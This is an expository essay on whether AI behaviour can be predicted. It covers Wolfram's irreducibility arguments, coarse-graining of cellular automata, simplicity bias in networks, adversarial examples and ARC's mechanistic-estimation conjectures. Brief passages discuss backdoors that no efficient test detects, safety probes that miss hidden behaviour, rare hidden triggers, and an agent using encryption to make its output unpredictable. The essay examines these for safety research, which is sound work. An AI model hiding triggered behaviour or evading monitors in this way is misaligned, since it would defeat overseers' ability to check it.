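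In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram studied what training produces by replacing neural networks with "rule arrays", which are easier to inspect. A rule array is a grid in which each position has its own rule, chosen from two options. Data enters at the top and passes down row by row. The choice of rule at each position serves as a weight does in a neural network. Wolfram trained an array by changing the rule at one random position at a time and keeping the change unless it made the result worse.

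This crude method worked on a range of tasks. In one, the array had to turn a single black cell into a pattern that died out after exactly 50 steps. Training an array to compute a numerical function with two output values took 50,000 attempted changes. He also trained arrays to reproduce logical functions of three inputs.

Wolfram could not identify a mechanism in most of the successful arrays. For the 50-step task, he could build a simple solution by hand, with a single copy of the second rule in the right spot, but training didn't normally find it. He concludes that machine learning picks out complicated computations that happen to give the right results, and compares it to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. He also infers that a system whose behaviour people can guarantee in advance has to be computationally reducible, and will therefore lack the full power of computation.

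The experiments show that a very simple search can produce solutions that people can't interpret. They are weaker evidence that the solutions are irreducible. Wolfram infers this from how complicated they look, but that inference can be unreliable, because Rule 90 can also produce complicated patterns, and those can be predicted with a shortcut.

A messy mechanism can also produce behaviour that is easy to predict. An array that correctly computes a logical function of three inputs may look chaotic inside, but a table with eight lines gives its output for every input. Even the array trained on the numerical function was fairly regular overall. When Wolfram ran it on every possible input, including kinds not used in training, the most common result was a blank row, and the next most common were the two correct output values. But he couldn't find a simple way to tell which unfamiliar input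 would lead to which result.

In July 2026, Wolfram's *Towards a Theory of Bugs* applied the argument to software errors. It examined tiny programs for Turing's idealised machine, many of which seem to add 1 to any number. One gives the right answer for every input from 0 to 6, then turns 7 into 9. Another is correct up to 62 but turns 63 into 72. Other programs behave normally until one particular input sends them into an endless loop.

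These would surprise someone who has tried only small numbers, but some are easy to find and describe. The program that fails at 7 also fails at 15, 23 and every eighth number after that, and Wolfram gives a formula for the size of the error. A tester who tried 100 random inputs from a wide range would have less than two chances in a million of missing the error. Wolfram also gives harder examples, including a short symbolic expression that keeps changing for 137,356,329 steps and then stops.

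Wolfram's general argument is that people would have no reason to run a program if they could foresee everything it would do. He concludes that any program worth running must do something they can't foresee, and probably a great deal, by the Principle of Computational Equivalence. But foreseeing a program's output is different from foreseeing that the output will be acceptable. A proof that a sorting program always sorts correctly doesn't supply the sorted list, so people still have a reason to run it. Wolfram himself gives proofs that some of his adding machines are correct for every input.

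He is more pessimistic about neural networks. He writes that, like trained wild animals, they can't be relied on with certainty, because some irreducible behaviour may always "spurt out". He is ruling out certainty here, not estimating how often a network will misbehave. In the same essay he says that bugs can be as rare as one can imagine.

Some AI safety researchers have used irreducibility to argue against relying on interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and internal activity. They compare an advanced AI and its surroundings to an ecosystem, where so many parts affect each other that nobody can skip ahead to the outcome. They argue that detailed internal data provides no shortcut, and that the most efficient way to find out what an agent will do is to run it in the exact environment where it will work. As a warning, they cite the Human Brain Project,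 a European effort to simulate the brain that fell far short of its aim. They expect robust predictions to come only from coarse models that answer a few questions, so they prefer simple safeguards such as limiting the actions an AI can take.

The comparison with the brain is imperfect because the Human Brain Project lacked basic data, including a full map of the brain's connections, whereas a developer has every weight of its network. Even if an agent's full course of action is irreducible, a narrower question, such as whether the network responds to a particular hidden trigger, may take less computation to answer. If predicting an agent's behaviour requires reproducing its exact environment, the argument also counts against testing, since a test environment is never quite the same as the real one.

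### Simpler rules at a larger scale

Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, used a method called coarse-graining to look for similar summaries of cellular automata. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and translated each block into one coarse cell. Then they looked for a new rule for the coarse cells such that, for any starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then translating gives exactly the same result as translating first and running the new rule once.

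Rule 146, which looks random, can be summarised in this way with blocks of three. It outputs 1 for the combinations 111, 100 and 001, and 0 for the rest. The translation makes a coarse cell 1 if its block is 111, and 0 otherwise. Under rule 146, three adjacent 1s can come only from five adjacent 1s in the previous step, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. A block is therefore 111 after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were 111 at the start.

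This means a coarse cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1, which is rule 128, a class 1 rule. Under rule 128, every stretch of 1s loses a cell at each end per step, so anyone can calculate when it will disappear. The prediction is exact even though most of the fine detail of rule 146 remains unknown.

It also soon becomes uninformative. If each cell in the starting row is equally likely to be 0 or 1, only one coarse cell in 512 is 1 after three steps of rule 146, and only one in 32,768 after six. From then on, the forecast for nearly every block is only that it isn't 111.

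Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules, including rules in every class. The 16 exceptions are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image or colour-swapped versions. The researchers didn't know whether these 16 rules resist all coarse-graining or their own search had run out of computing power.

For blocks of seven cells there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible translations into two values. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) presents a search method that abandons a translation as soon as it leads to a contradiction. Run on a laptop, the search covered all pairs of elementary rules with blocks of up to seven cells. It found 56 new coarse-grainings but none for the 16 exceptions, and whether any exist was left open. So no simpler large-scale rule of this kind is known for Rule 30, Wolfram's best-known example.

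Rule 110 does have one, but it is trivial. The rule can never produce the sequence 01010, so the sequence can appear only in the starting row. If the translation turns 01010 into 1 and every other block of five into 0, all the coarse cells are 0 after one coarse step and stay that way. This correctly predicts that something will never happen in a universal system, which is the form a safety guarantee takes. But Israeli and Goldenfeld chose this sequence because they could make a prediction about it, not because it matters whether it appears.

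Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006) give a less trivial example in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. A 14-state universal automaton has a four-state summary if the unspecified parts of its rule are filled in suitably. The summary tracks three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the more complicated activity around them.

They also argue that almost every cellular automaton has some coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough. In samples of 10,000 rules, the share with at least one block that can't reappear later approached 100% as the blocks grew. Every such rule has the same trivial kind of summary as rule 110. In further experiments with random rules, they required half the block types to translate to 0 and half to 1. Summaries again became easier to find as the rule tables became more regular, and any automaton's rule table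 becomes more regular when its cells are grouped into larger blocks. They have numerical evidence for the connection between regularity and summaries but no proof.

### Are the predictable summaries the useful ones?

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility, however defined, guarantees unpredictability only if prediction requires complete success. If irreducibility means undecidability, it rules out only a single method that works in all cases, as CSER said of Rice's theorem. If it means that no faster algorithm exists, it rules out a shortcut only over long times and with infinite precision. Scientists rarely need either, and requiring complete success would make every natural process count as unpredictable.

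This corrects a common inference, but it doesn't show that good approximate forecasts are usually available. Accepting less precision may help a lot in some systems, but it wouldn't help predict the output of a pseudorandom generator, if such generators exist, when the seed is unknown.

Wolfram concedes that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects of its behaviour that take little work to predict. A system can therefore be irreducible as a whole even though a particular question about it is easy to answer. Someone who wants to predict whether an AI will behave acceptably needs to know whether that question falls in one of these pockets.

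The answer depends partly on who chooses the questions. Wolfram suggests that physics succeeds because its laws concern the regularities people can grasp, while medicine has to deal with whatever goes wrong in a body. Rule 184 is a crude model of one-lane traffic in which each 1 is a car that moves right if the next space is empty. It is a fortunate case because one of Israeli and Goldenfeld's summaries tracks empty road, flowing traffic and jams, which is roughly what a traffic planner would want to know. For large neural networks, Wolfram points to the smooth curves of average error during training. He doubts that such regularities will necessarily reveal how a network processes information, and says a science of machine learning would need regularities that match things people can measure and care about.

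Two automata in Wolfram's essay on bugs show how much can depend on the question. Both seem to double their input, turning a block of n coloured cells into a block of 2n. Both go through a complicated phase first, and the time they take to settle fluctuates irregularly around a simple trend, about 7.16n steps for one and 9n for the other. Wolfram can prove that the 9n automaton always doubles its input, because a white border encloses the complicated region, never moves outwards, and keeps moving inwards until nothing complicated is left. He has no such proof for the other automaton. It has doubled every input he tried up to 100,000, but he can't rule out a failure beyond that.

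## Does training produce functions that are easier to predict?

A yes-or-no function of seven bits can be written as a table of 2^7 = 128 rows with one output each. Each output is 0 or 1, so there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Nearly all of them have no description much shorter than the table's 128 bits. There are fewer than 2^118 descriptions of under 118 bits, so fewer than one function in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than its table.

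If someone picks one of these functions at random, its outputs on 127 inputs give no clue to its output on the last one. A predictor without the table lacks information, so more computing power won't help. Trained networks would be just as unpredictable from the outside if training picked from this list at random. Yao's calculations treated AI systems roughly that way, and most of Wolfram's programs also come from complete lists. But developers start from a particular type of formula and fit it to data, and both steps favour some functions over others.

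### Networks with random weights

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a neural network before any training. It had seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output, and could represent almost all of the 2^128 possible functions. They drew its weights at random, recorded its output for every combination of inputs, and repeated this up to ten billion times.

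Some functions came up repeatedly in the ten billion draws. If every function were equally likely, the draws would almost certainly all have been different. The rth most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128, so the most common function should turn up in about one network in 89. Over the whole list of functions, the formula implies that the most likely is about 39 orders of magnitude more probable than the least likely. Most of that range is extrapolated, because only about ten orders of magnitude can be measured directly with ten billion draws.

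The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity with a Lempel-Ziv method, which works like a file compressor and counts the new patterns it finds as it reads through the table. All the high-probability functions scored low. Other measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results. This is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to represent functions with short descriptions far more often than a uniform random choice would. A larger network that labels photographs showed the same pattern on a sample of 1,000 images.

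The researchers connect this to a general bound. When a simple procedure turns random numbers into an output x, the probability of x is at most 2^(−aK + b), where K is roughly the length of the shortest description of x, and a and b depend only on the procedure. Simple outputs can be common because many different settings of a network's weights can produce them. For example, a network whose last step adds a very large constant answers "yes" to everything, whatever its other weights are. The bound implies that any bias must be towards simple outputs, but it doesn't prove that a procedure is biased.

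A function with a short description can still be hard to predict. Rule 30 has an eight-bit description, and a pseudorandom generator is a short program. The Lempel-Ziv measure partly avoids this problem because it counts only patterns visible in the table. It would therefore rate a pseudorandom table as complex, but it doesn't measure how long the function takes to compute.

### Sensitivity to small changes

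People often forecast from similar cases, so if a network answered "yes" to one input, they expect "yes" for a slightly different one. Sensitivity measures how reliable such forecasts are. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of single-bit changes that would alter the output, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. A random function of n bits has an average sensitivity of about n/2. Parity, the function that indicates whether the number of 1s is even, has the highest possible average sensitivity, n, because changing any bit alters the output.

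De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved that very wide ReLU networks with random weights are much less sensitive to input changes than random functions. For an input of n bits, the nearest input with a different answer is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bit flips away. The number of random flips needed to change the answer grows in proportion to n, and was about n/3 in simulations. For a random function, the nearest input with a different answer is on average one flip away, and random flipping takes two flips on average to change the answer.

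By these formulas, changing the network's output for a 10,000-bit input takes about 13 bit flips if they are well chosen and about 3,300 if they are random. So the same network can be very stable under random noise even though a few deliberate flips can change its output.

Parity also shows that a function can be simple without having low sensitivity. It has a very short description, yet De Palma and colleagues' result implies that a network with random weights becomes exponentially less likely to compute it as inputs get longer. Anyone who knows the rule can easily predict parity's output, but reasoning from neighbouring inputs won't help someone who doesn't.

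### What happens after training

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether the bias toward simple functions in random networks carries over to trained ones. They again used seven-bit functions, but chose units that let them adjust this bias. With these units, a wider spread of starting weights makes the network's response more chaotic and weakens the bias.

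Each network was trained on 64 rows of a target function's table until it got them all right, then tested on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit any given 64 rows, so a learner that picked among them at random would do no better than chance on the rest. On simple targets, the strongly biased networks did much better than chance, and the weakly biased ones made significantly more errors. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

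Mingard and colleagues estimate that even in the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This wasn't enough to make a simple function the likely result, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^−K, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to produce a function of any complexity. If the probability falls only as 2^−0.8K, the functions at complexity 100 are together about a million times as likely as those at complexity 0.

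The researchers then used random networks to predict the results of training. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the probability that random weights produce a function at that level by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m random examples. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about one chance in 850 of fitting 64 examples. The predictions closely matched how often training produced functions at each level. This suggests that training mostly selects from functions that are already likely under random weights.

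The evidence is weaker for larger networks, which were too big for the same calculation. On handwritten digits and small photographs, deeper networks and a wider spread of starting weights again led to more errors. Mingard and colleagues also think that other biases, which come from the training method, probably explain much of the success of models such as GPT-4. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) found that the bias depends on design choices, especially the type of unit, and that the usual choices are not the best for some real tasks. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) adds that other parts of the architecture also affect the bias. Simplicity bias is therefore common in standard designs, but developers can weaken it.

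### Transformers

Large language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to let each position in the input draw on the others. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time. When they drew weights evenly from a wide range, most transformers had very low sensitivity, while LSTMs had more, though still less than random functions. With the starting weights that developers normally use, both had low sensitivity, but transformers had less than LSTMs.

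They then trained both types on 1,000 random 40-bit strings, each labelled by coin flip, so the networks could only memorise the labels. Once both had fitted every label, the transformers were still much less sensitive than the LSTMs. Sensitivity rose gradually during training in both designs, as it also did on two collections of film reviews, where the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

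If a function has low average sensitivity, a predictor can put a low limit on how often small random errors in the input will change the output. When each bit of a random input flips with probability p, the chance that the output changes is at most p times the average sensitivity. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, use this inequality to explain why transformers tolerate noisy inputs. If each bit has a 1% chance of flipping, the output of a function with an average sensitivity of 2 changes at most 2% of the time, while the output of parity on 40 bits changes about 28% of the time.

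Transformers usually fail to learn parity (whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s), even though some weights compute it. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) showed that on long inputs, slight changes to those weights give much worse results. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) studied an idealised transformer. They proved that on long enough inputs, random weights almost surely give a function with many inputs where changing any single bit leaves the output the same. Parity has no such inputs, so the weights that produce it have zero volume in the space of possible weights.

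The same theorem covers the function that copies the first bit, which has an average sensitivity of only 1. That function is very easy to predict, so the functions transformers fail to learn aren't always hard for people to predict. The theorem also applies only when inputs are long relative to the network's size, so a real transformer may well copy the first bit of a short input. In experiments, Kövér and colleagues found that the tendency towards low sensitivity persisted after training, and that transformers reliably learned majority, the function that reports whether most bits are 1s.

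A simple function can still surprise people if it isn't the one they had in mind. Peters and colleagues trained transformers on inputs with random errors. For many target functions, the transformers scored close to the best possible on equally noisy test data but did badly on clean inputs, because they had learned something simpler than the target. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on data in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the simplest one. Scrambling that feature reduced their performance to chance, while scrambling all the others left it perfect.

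Someone who assumed that a network used every feature would correctly predict its results in ordinary testing but not after a distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in training or testing. Someone who knew which feature the network relied on could predict both results. The wrong forecast is therefore due to missing information, not to the need for a long computation.

### Could a second network predict the first?

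There is also a general argument that learned behaviour should be predictable. A trained network learned its behaviour from a limited number of examples in a feasible amount of time. A predictor can use the same method to train a second network on fresh examples from the same source. If each network is wrong on at most 2% of inputs, the two disagree on at most 4%, so the predictor can use the second to forecast the first with at least 96% accuracy, without needing the first network's weights.

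The usual formal standard for this kind of learning is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Under the definition in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016), a method learns a class of functions if, for every function in the class and every input distribution, it has a high probability of finding a function that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The time it takes must grow polynomially with the input length and 1/ε.

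The guarantee is about averages, so it can hold even when failures are unpredictable. In the example, always predicting that the first network will be right is correct at least 98% of the time, which is better than the guaranteed 96%. The second network helps predict the first's failures only to the extent that both go wrong on the same inputs, which has to be measured.

The two networks may make different errors. Mingard and colleagues trained a thousand networks on the same 64 rows from different starting weights, and the networks learned many different functions. When the training examples don't determine an answer, the network's answer depends partly on its random starting weights. Someone who has neither those weights nor the trained ones lacks information needed to predict it.

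The guarantee also applies only to inputs from the distribution that supplied the examples. Two networks that agree on almost all daytime photographs may disagree on photographs taken at night. Predicting this way requires training a second network and then running it, and that network may be as large as the original, so the method isn't a shortcut. Smaller copies sometimes work well, but the argument doesn't show that they will.

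In another version of the argument, the predictor collects the first network's answers and trains a copy on them, which could reproduce the first network's mistakes as well. This works only if the training method can learn whatever function the first network computes. Its success on the original task doesn't show that it can.

Shamir shows that a natural-looking input distribution isn't enough to make a function learnable by ordinary training, and neither is a natural-looking target function. One of his examples is a target that rises and falls like a wave as a weighted sum of the inputs increases. A small network can represent this target, but even when the inputs follow a smooth bell curve, the gradient, which training uses to adjust each weight, contains almost no information about it. A predictor trained in the ordinary way would therefore fail to copy such a network.

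The same result makes it unlikely that the developer's network would have learned the function, at least from similar data, though someone could still set the weights directly to compute it. So gradient training largely doesn't find the functions that it can't copy.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong, although a person would see no relevant difference. Since 2013, researchers attacking standard image classifiers have repeatedly found such inputs very close to most ordinary photographs.

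De Palma and colleagues measured these distances in small networks trained to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from an image of 784 black or white pixels. The networks were right on about 98.8% of test images. Changing their answer took an average of about 10.5 well-chosen pixel changes for images they had classified correctly, and 2.3 for images they had got wrong.

These changes took little computation to find. At each step, the search flipped the pixel that pushed the output furthest towards the other answer. Trying each of 784 pixels about ten times takes roughly 8,000 runs of a tiny network. A bad input can therefore be close to a good one and still be computationally easy to find. Adversarial examples contradict the prediction that similar inputs will get the same answer.

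Geometry explains part of this. Suppose all strings of 10,000 bits are equally likely, and choose any set that holds 1% of them, such as the inputs on which some classifier is wrong. Let d be the smallest number of bit changes that would move a given string into the set. Changing one bit of the string changes d by at most 1. By McDiarmid's inequality, the probability that any such function of n independent bits is t or more below its mean is at most e^(−2t²/n), and the same bound holds for being t or more above it.

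For the 1% of strings in the set, d is 0, so it is below its mean by the full value of the mean. The bound on the chance of this, e^(−2 × mean²/10,000), must therefore be at least 0.01, which means the mean can't exceed about 152. The chance that d is more than another 152 above the mean is at most 1%. So at least 99% of all strings are within about 304 changes of the set, although two random strings typically differ in about 5,000 places.

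Making the set rarer has little effect. A set with only one string in a billion is still within about 474 changes of 99% of strings. For some sets, the bound is fairly close to the number of changes actually needed. About 1% of strings have at least 5,117 ones, and 99% have at least 4,884, so 233 changes are enough to bring 99% of strings up to 5,117 ones.

This result proves that a nearby error exists but doesn't show how to find it. More than 10^589 strings lie within 304 changes of a given one. The search on handwritten digits succeeded because each flip changed the output by a measurable amount, which helped in choosing the next flip. If the output gave no sign of a nearby error, the searcher might have to try strings without guidance.

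The inequality requires independent bits, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to match, so natural data may behave differently. As an extreme case, suppose a camera produces only all-black and all-white images of 10,000 pixels, equally often. The black half of its images is then 10,000 pixel changes away from the white half. If a model errs on 1% of real photographs, those photographs could likewise be far from most others.

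The altered string may also be one that no camera would produce, although an attacker can still submit it. De Palma and colleagues' experiment shows that training matters too. Random strings of 784 bits were only about 4.3 bit changes from a different answer, while correctly classified digits were more than twice as far away. The evidence that photographs have adversarial neighbours therefore comes from experiments, because the geometry doesn't prove it.

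### Could training hide behaviour from every efficient test?

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can contain behaviour that no efficient test detects. Haralambiev (2026) claims in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that ordinary optimisation can push models towards such behaviour without anyone intending it.

He presents this as a hypothesis and accepts that whether training produces functions that hard is an empirical question. His experiments don't answer it, because they show only that particular detectors missed unwanted behaviour, not that every efficient test would. The behaviour also appeared whenever users raised one everyday topic, so ordinary questions would have revealed it. He notes that the earlier hardness results depend on an adversary who deliberately builds the network.

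Most of the evidence from small networks counts against the claim that hard-to-predict behaviour is typical. A function whose outputs look random to every efficient test must have an average sensitivity close to half the input length, because otherwise flipping single input bits would distinguish it from a random function. Transformers with random or trained weights usually have a much lower average sensitivity. Training would also have trouble finding such a function, because its outputs on some inputs would give no usable information about its outputs on others.

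This evidence is less reassuring about rare hidden behaviour. A network could act normally on all but one input in a billion and still have low average sensitivity and a good test score. There is no obvious reason ordinary training would add a cryptographic trigger for those few inputs, but that doesn't prove it never does. Nobody can sample functions from a frontier model as Valle Pérez and colleagues did from a network with seven-bit inputs.

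An agent that can run other programs can produce hard-to-predict output even if its own weights compute a simple function. For example, it can use ordinary encryption software to produce output that is infeasible to predict without the key.

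## Can average behaviour be calculated without running the system?

Simplicity bias gives some reason to expect regularities inside a trained network, but a predictor would still have to find and use them. Sampling does neither, because it averages the network's outputs without examining its weights. Mechanistic estimation instead calculates average behaviour from the weights and structure, without running the network on sampled inputs. If it gives a better estimate than sampling for the same amount of computation, there is a shortcut for predicting at least the network's average behaviour.

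The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, has made this its main goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of the possible gain. Suppose a detector inspects a model's outputs and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent, so they all hold with probability (10^−6)^3 = 10^−18. Plain sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find one such case. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about a million runs each, and multiply the results.

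Three million runs would give only a rough answer, because each condition occurs on average about once in a million runs. Estimating each probability to within about 10% takes 100 million runs per condition, which is still far fewer than 10^18.

The reduction in runs depends entirely on the three conditions being independent, which sampling can't establish. If all three occurred together once in ten billion inputs, 300 million runs would probably contain no such case, and the estimate of 10^−18 would be too low by a factor of 100 million. The predictor has to examine the model's internals to establish that the conditions don't influence each other and have no common cause.

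### The matching sampling principle

ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It concerns an estimator, a program that receives a network's weights, a tolerance ε and an explanation of the network's structure. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights. It is written for the estimator in some formal language, and ARC expects that people may find it as incomprehensible as the network itself. The principle claims that for every architecture there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights an explanation, such that:

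- the estimator takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network;
- its mean squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output;
- it is "mechanistic".

Sampling with 1/ε² runs gives a typical error of exactly ε times the output's standard deviation. With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator may use as much computation as 10,000 runs, and its typical error must be at most 1% of the standard deviation.

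As it stands, the explanation could satisfy all this by simply stating the average. ARC therefore splits the network's input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator must give the average over x for a context chosen at random, and the error bound becomes

E_c[(estimate − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))],

where M is the network and E_c and E_x are averages over c and x. If there are enough contexts, a short explanation can't list all the answers.

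ARC believes the principle because it thinks a large discrepancy needs a cause. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits as input and a simple calculation suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling would reveal the difference after about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit share inputs. In the formula "(a and b) and (b and c)", each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so treating them as independent gives 1/16, but the right answer is 1/8 because b appears in both. Given an explanation that includes the shared input, the estimator can correct the mistake without running the circuit.

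Alternatively, only ten of the 100 bits might affect the output, with the circuit outputting 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations for no further reason. The explanation can identify the ten bits, but the estimator still has to check the combinations. If it has time to check only half of them, it does only slightly better than sampling. ARC therefore claims only that the estimator can match sampling in general. It expects much larger gains on trained networks because they have more structure, but this is a hope that doesn't follow from the principle.

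The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition, but it is essential because sampling meets the other two requirements. An earlier attempt, *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), defined heuristic estimators so broadly that sampling counted as one.

In June 2026, ARC researcher Mike Winer, who says he is giving only his own view, proposed a working rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. He applies it to every component of a model as well as to the whole. His example is the average of a score over all the numbers up to 2^30, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If the scores of 1,000 checked numbers add up to 20, sampling divides by 1,000 and gives an average of 0.02. A mechanistic estimator with no grounds for treating the scores as related uses an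 expected average of zero for the unchecked numbers, so it divides 20 by 2^30 and gives about 0.00000002.

Both methods can choose at random which numbers to check, but they differ in what they infer from the checks. Nobody has turned that difference into a mathematical test. Researchers can prove that a particular algorithm matches sampling on a particular kind of network, but they can't prove or refute the whole principle until someone defines its third requirement.

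### Do surprising facts always have an explanation?

The matching sampling principle assumes that when a network's behaviour differs greatly from the result of a simple calculation, there is a reason short enough to write down. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar principle, that an "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

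The principle is trivial unless the reason has to be short. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) gives the example of a hypothetical thousand-digit counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Checking every smaller prime would prove that the number is a counterexample, but the length of that proof would be exponential in the number of digits. The paper therefore suggests a version of the principle in which every outrageous coincidence has a reasonably efficient proof.

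ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* requires less than a proof. It considers reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs, that take 3n bits and return 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle of all possible strings, each of these inputs would have a one in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. About 1,024 of them should do so, and the chance that none does is about e^−1024, or 10^−445. Some circuits still have this property, and the reason can be obvious and very short. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

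The conjecture is that some polynomial-time checker can recognise all such reasons. For every circuit with the property, some polynomial-length advice must make the checker accept. For 99% of random circuits, no advice may make it accept. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every true claim of the form "no input does this" has a short proof. Most theorists think NP and coNP are different. ARC's conjecture is much weaker because it allows the checker some mistakes, although *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, with one plausible extra assumption, it implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

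Even if the conjecture is true, an accepted explanation doesn't guarantee that the property holds. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. The chance that it has the property is about 1/e, or 37%. Since the checker must accept every circuit that has the property, ARC concludes that the checker will also have to accept similar circuits that don't.

The conjecture also covers only extreme coincidences. Jacob Hilton of ARC gives the example of possibilities that take ten bits to specify and each have a 1% chance of occurring. There are 1,024 of them, so about ten will occur by chance alone. Similarly, a network that fails on a handful of inputs out of 2^100 may do so by chance, with nothing in its structure to explain why it fails on those inputs.

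Nobody has proved the conjecture. ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it even if it is true, because they can't rule out that some circuit has the property by pure luck. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC says it might lose confidence that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. Even if true, the conjecture would show only that explanations exist, not how to find them.

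### Following a distribution through a random network

The best concrete result so far is about untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the units in the previous layer and applies a simple function such as ReLU. All layers have the same width, n, the weights are random, and each input consists of n independent numbers drawn from a standard bell curve. The task is to find the average output of one particular network over all inputs, because the average over all random networks is zero by symmetry and therefore uninformative.

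The method, cumulant propagation, summarises each layer statistically using cumulants, numbers that describe a probability distribution in increasing detail. First-order cumulants are the means of the units. Second-order cumulants are the variances, which measure how much each unit varies, and the covariances, which measure how much pairs vary together. Third-order and higher cumulants describe relations among three or more units, or lopsidedness in a single one. These are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The user chooses K, the highest order to keep.

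At the input, every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0. The algorithm then alternates between two operations. The first accounts for the weights and adds no error, because the means, covariances and higher cumulants of weighted sums can be calculated exactly from those of the units being summed.

The second operation accounts for ReLU, which is harder to handle because of its kink at zero. The algorithm replaces ReLU with the first few terms of a Hermite expansion, a sum of polynomials of increasing degree. These terms give the best possible approximation when the input follows a given bell curve. Each unit gets its own expansion, matched to the unit's mean and variance.

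Before ReLU, two units in the first layer of a network of width 256 each have a mean of 0 and a variance of about 2, and a typical covariance between them is 0.1. After ReLU, each has a mean of about 0.56 and a variance of about 0.68. In the expansion for their covariance after ReLU, the first term halves the original covariance once for each unit, which gives 0.025. The next term depends on the square of the original covariance and adds only about 0.0004. Covariances between different units shrink as the network gets wider, so the terms that the algorithm drops matter less.

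The same reasoning fails for a unit's relation to itself, because a unit's variance stays at about 2 however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues therefore use a separate, more exact method for cumulants in which a unit appears more than once. When K is odd, they also keep one extra number that summarises the next order. Without these two corrections, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

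After the last layer, the algorithm returns the means in its summary as the estimate, without having run any inputs through the network.

### How much faster it is

One run of the network takes about n² operations for each layer, so sampling with 1/ε² runs takes on the order of n²/ε² operations. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² with on the order of n/ε² operations, fewer by a factor of n. Much of this reduction comes from storing high-order cumulants in compressed form. A full list of third-order cumulants for 256 units has 256³ entries, or nearly 17 million, while the size of the compressed form grows only with the square of the width.

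The theorem requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n². At width 256, that is one in 65,536, so the proven advantage begins roughly where sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. For coarser estimates, Wu and colleagues prove only that their method can match sampling. The theorem also covers only networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, holds on average over random weights, and treats the number of layers as fixed while the width grows.

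The experiments used ReLU networks with up to 12 hidden layers and widths of up to 256. To find the true averages, the researchers ran each network on about 17 billion inputs. With four hidden layers and width 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the factor was about 1,000. With eight, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants began to do worse than sampling.

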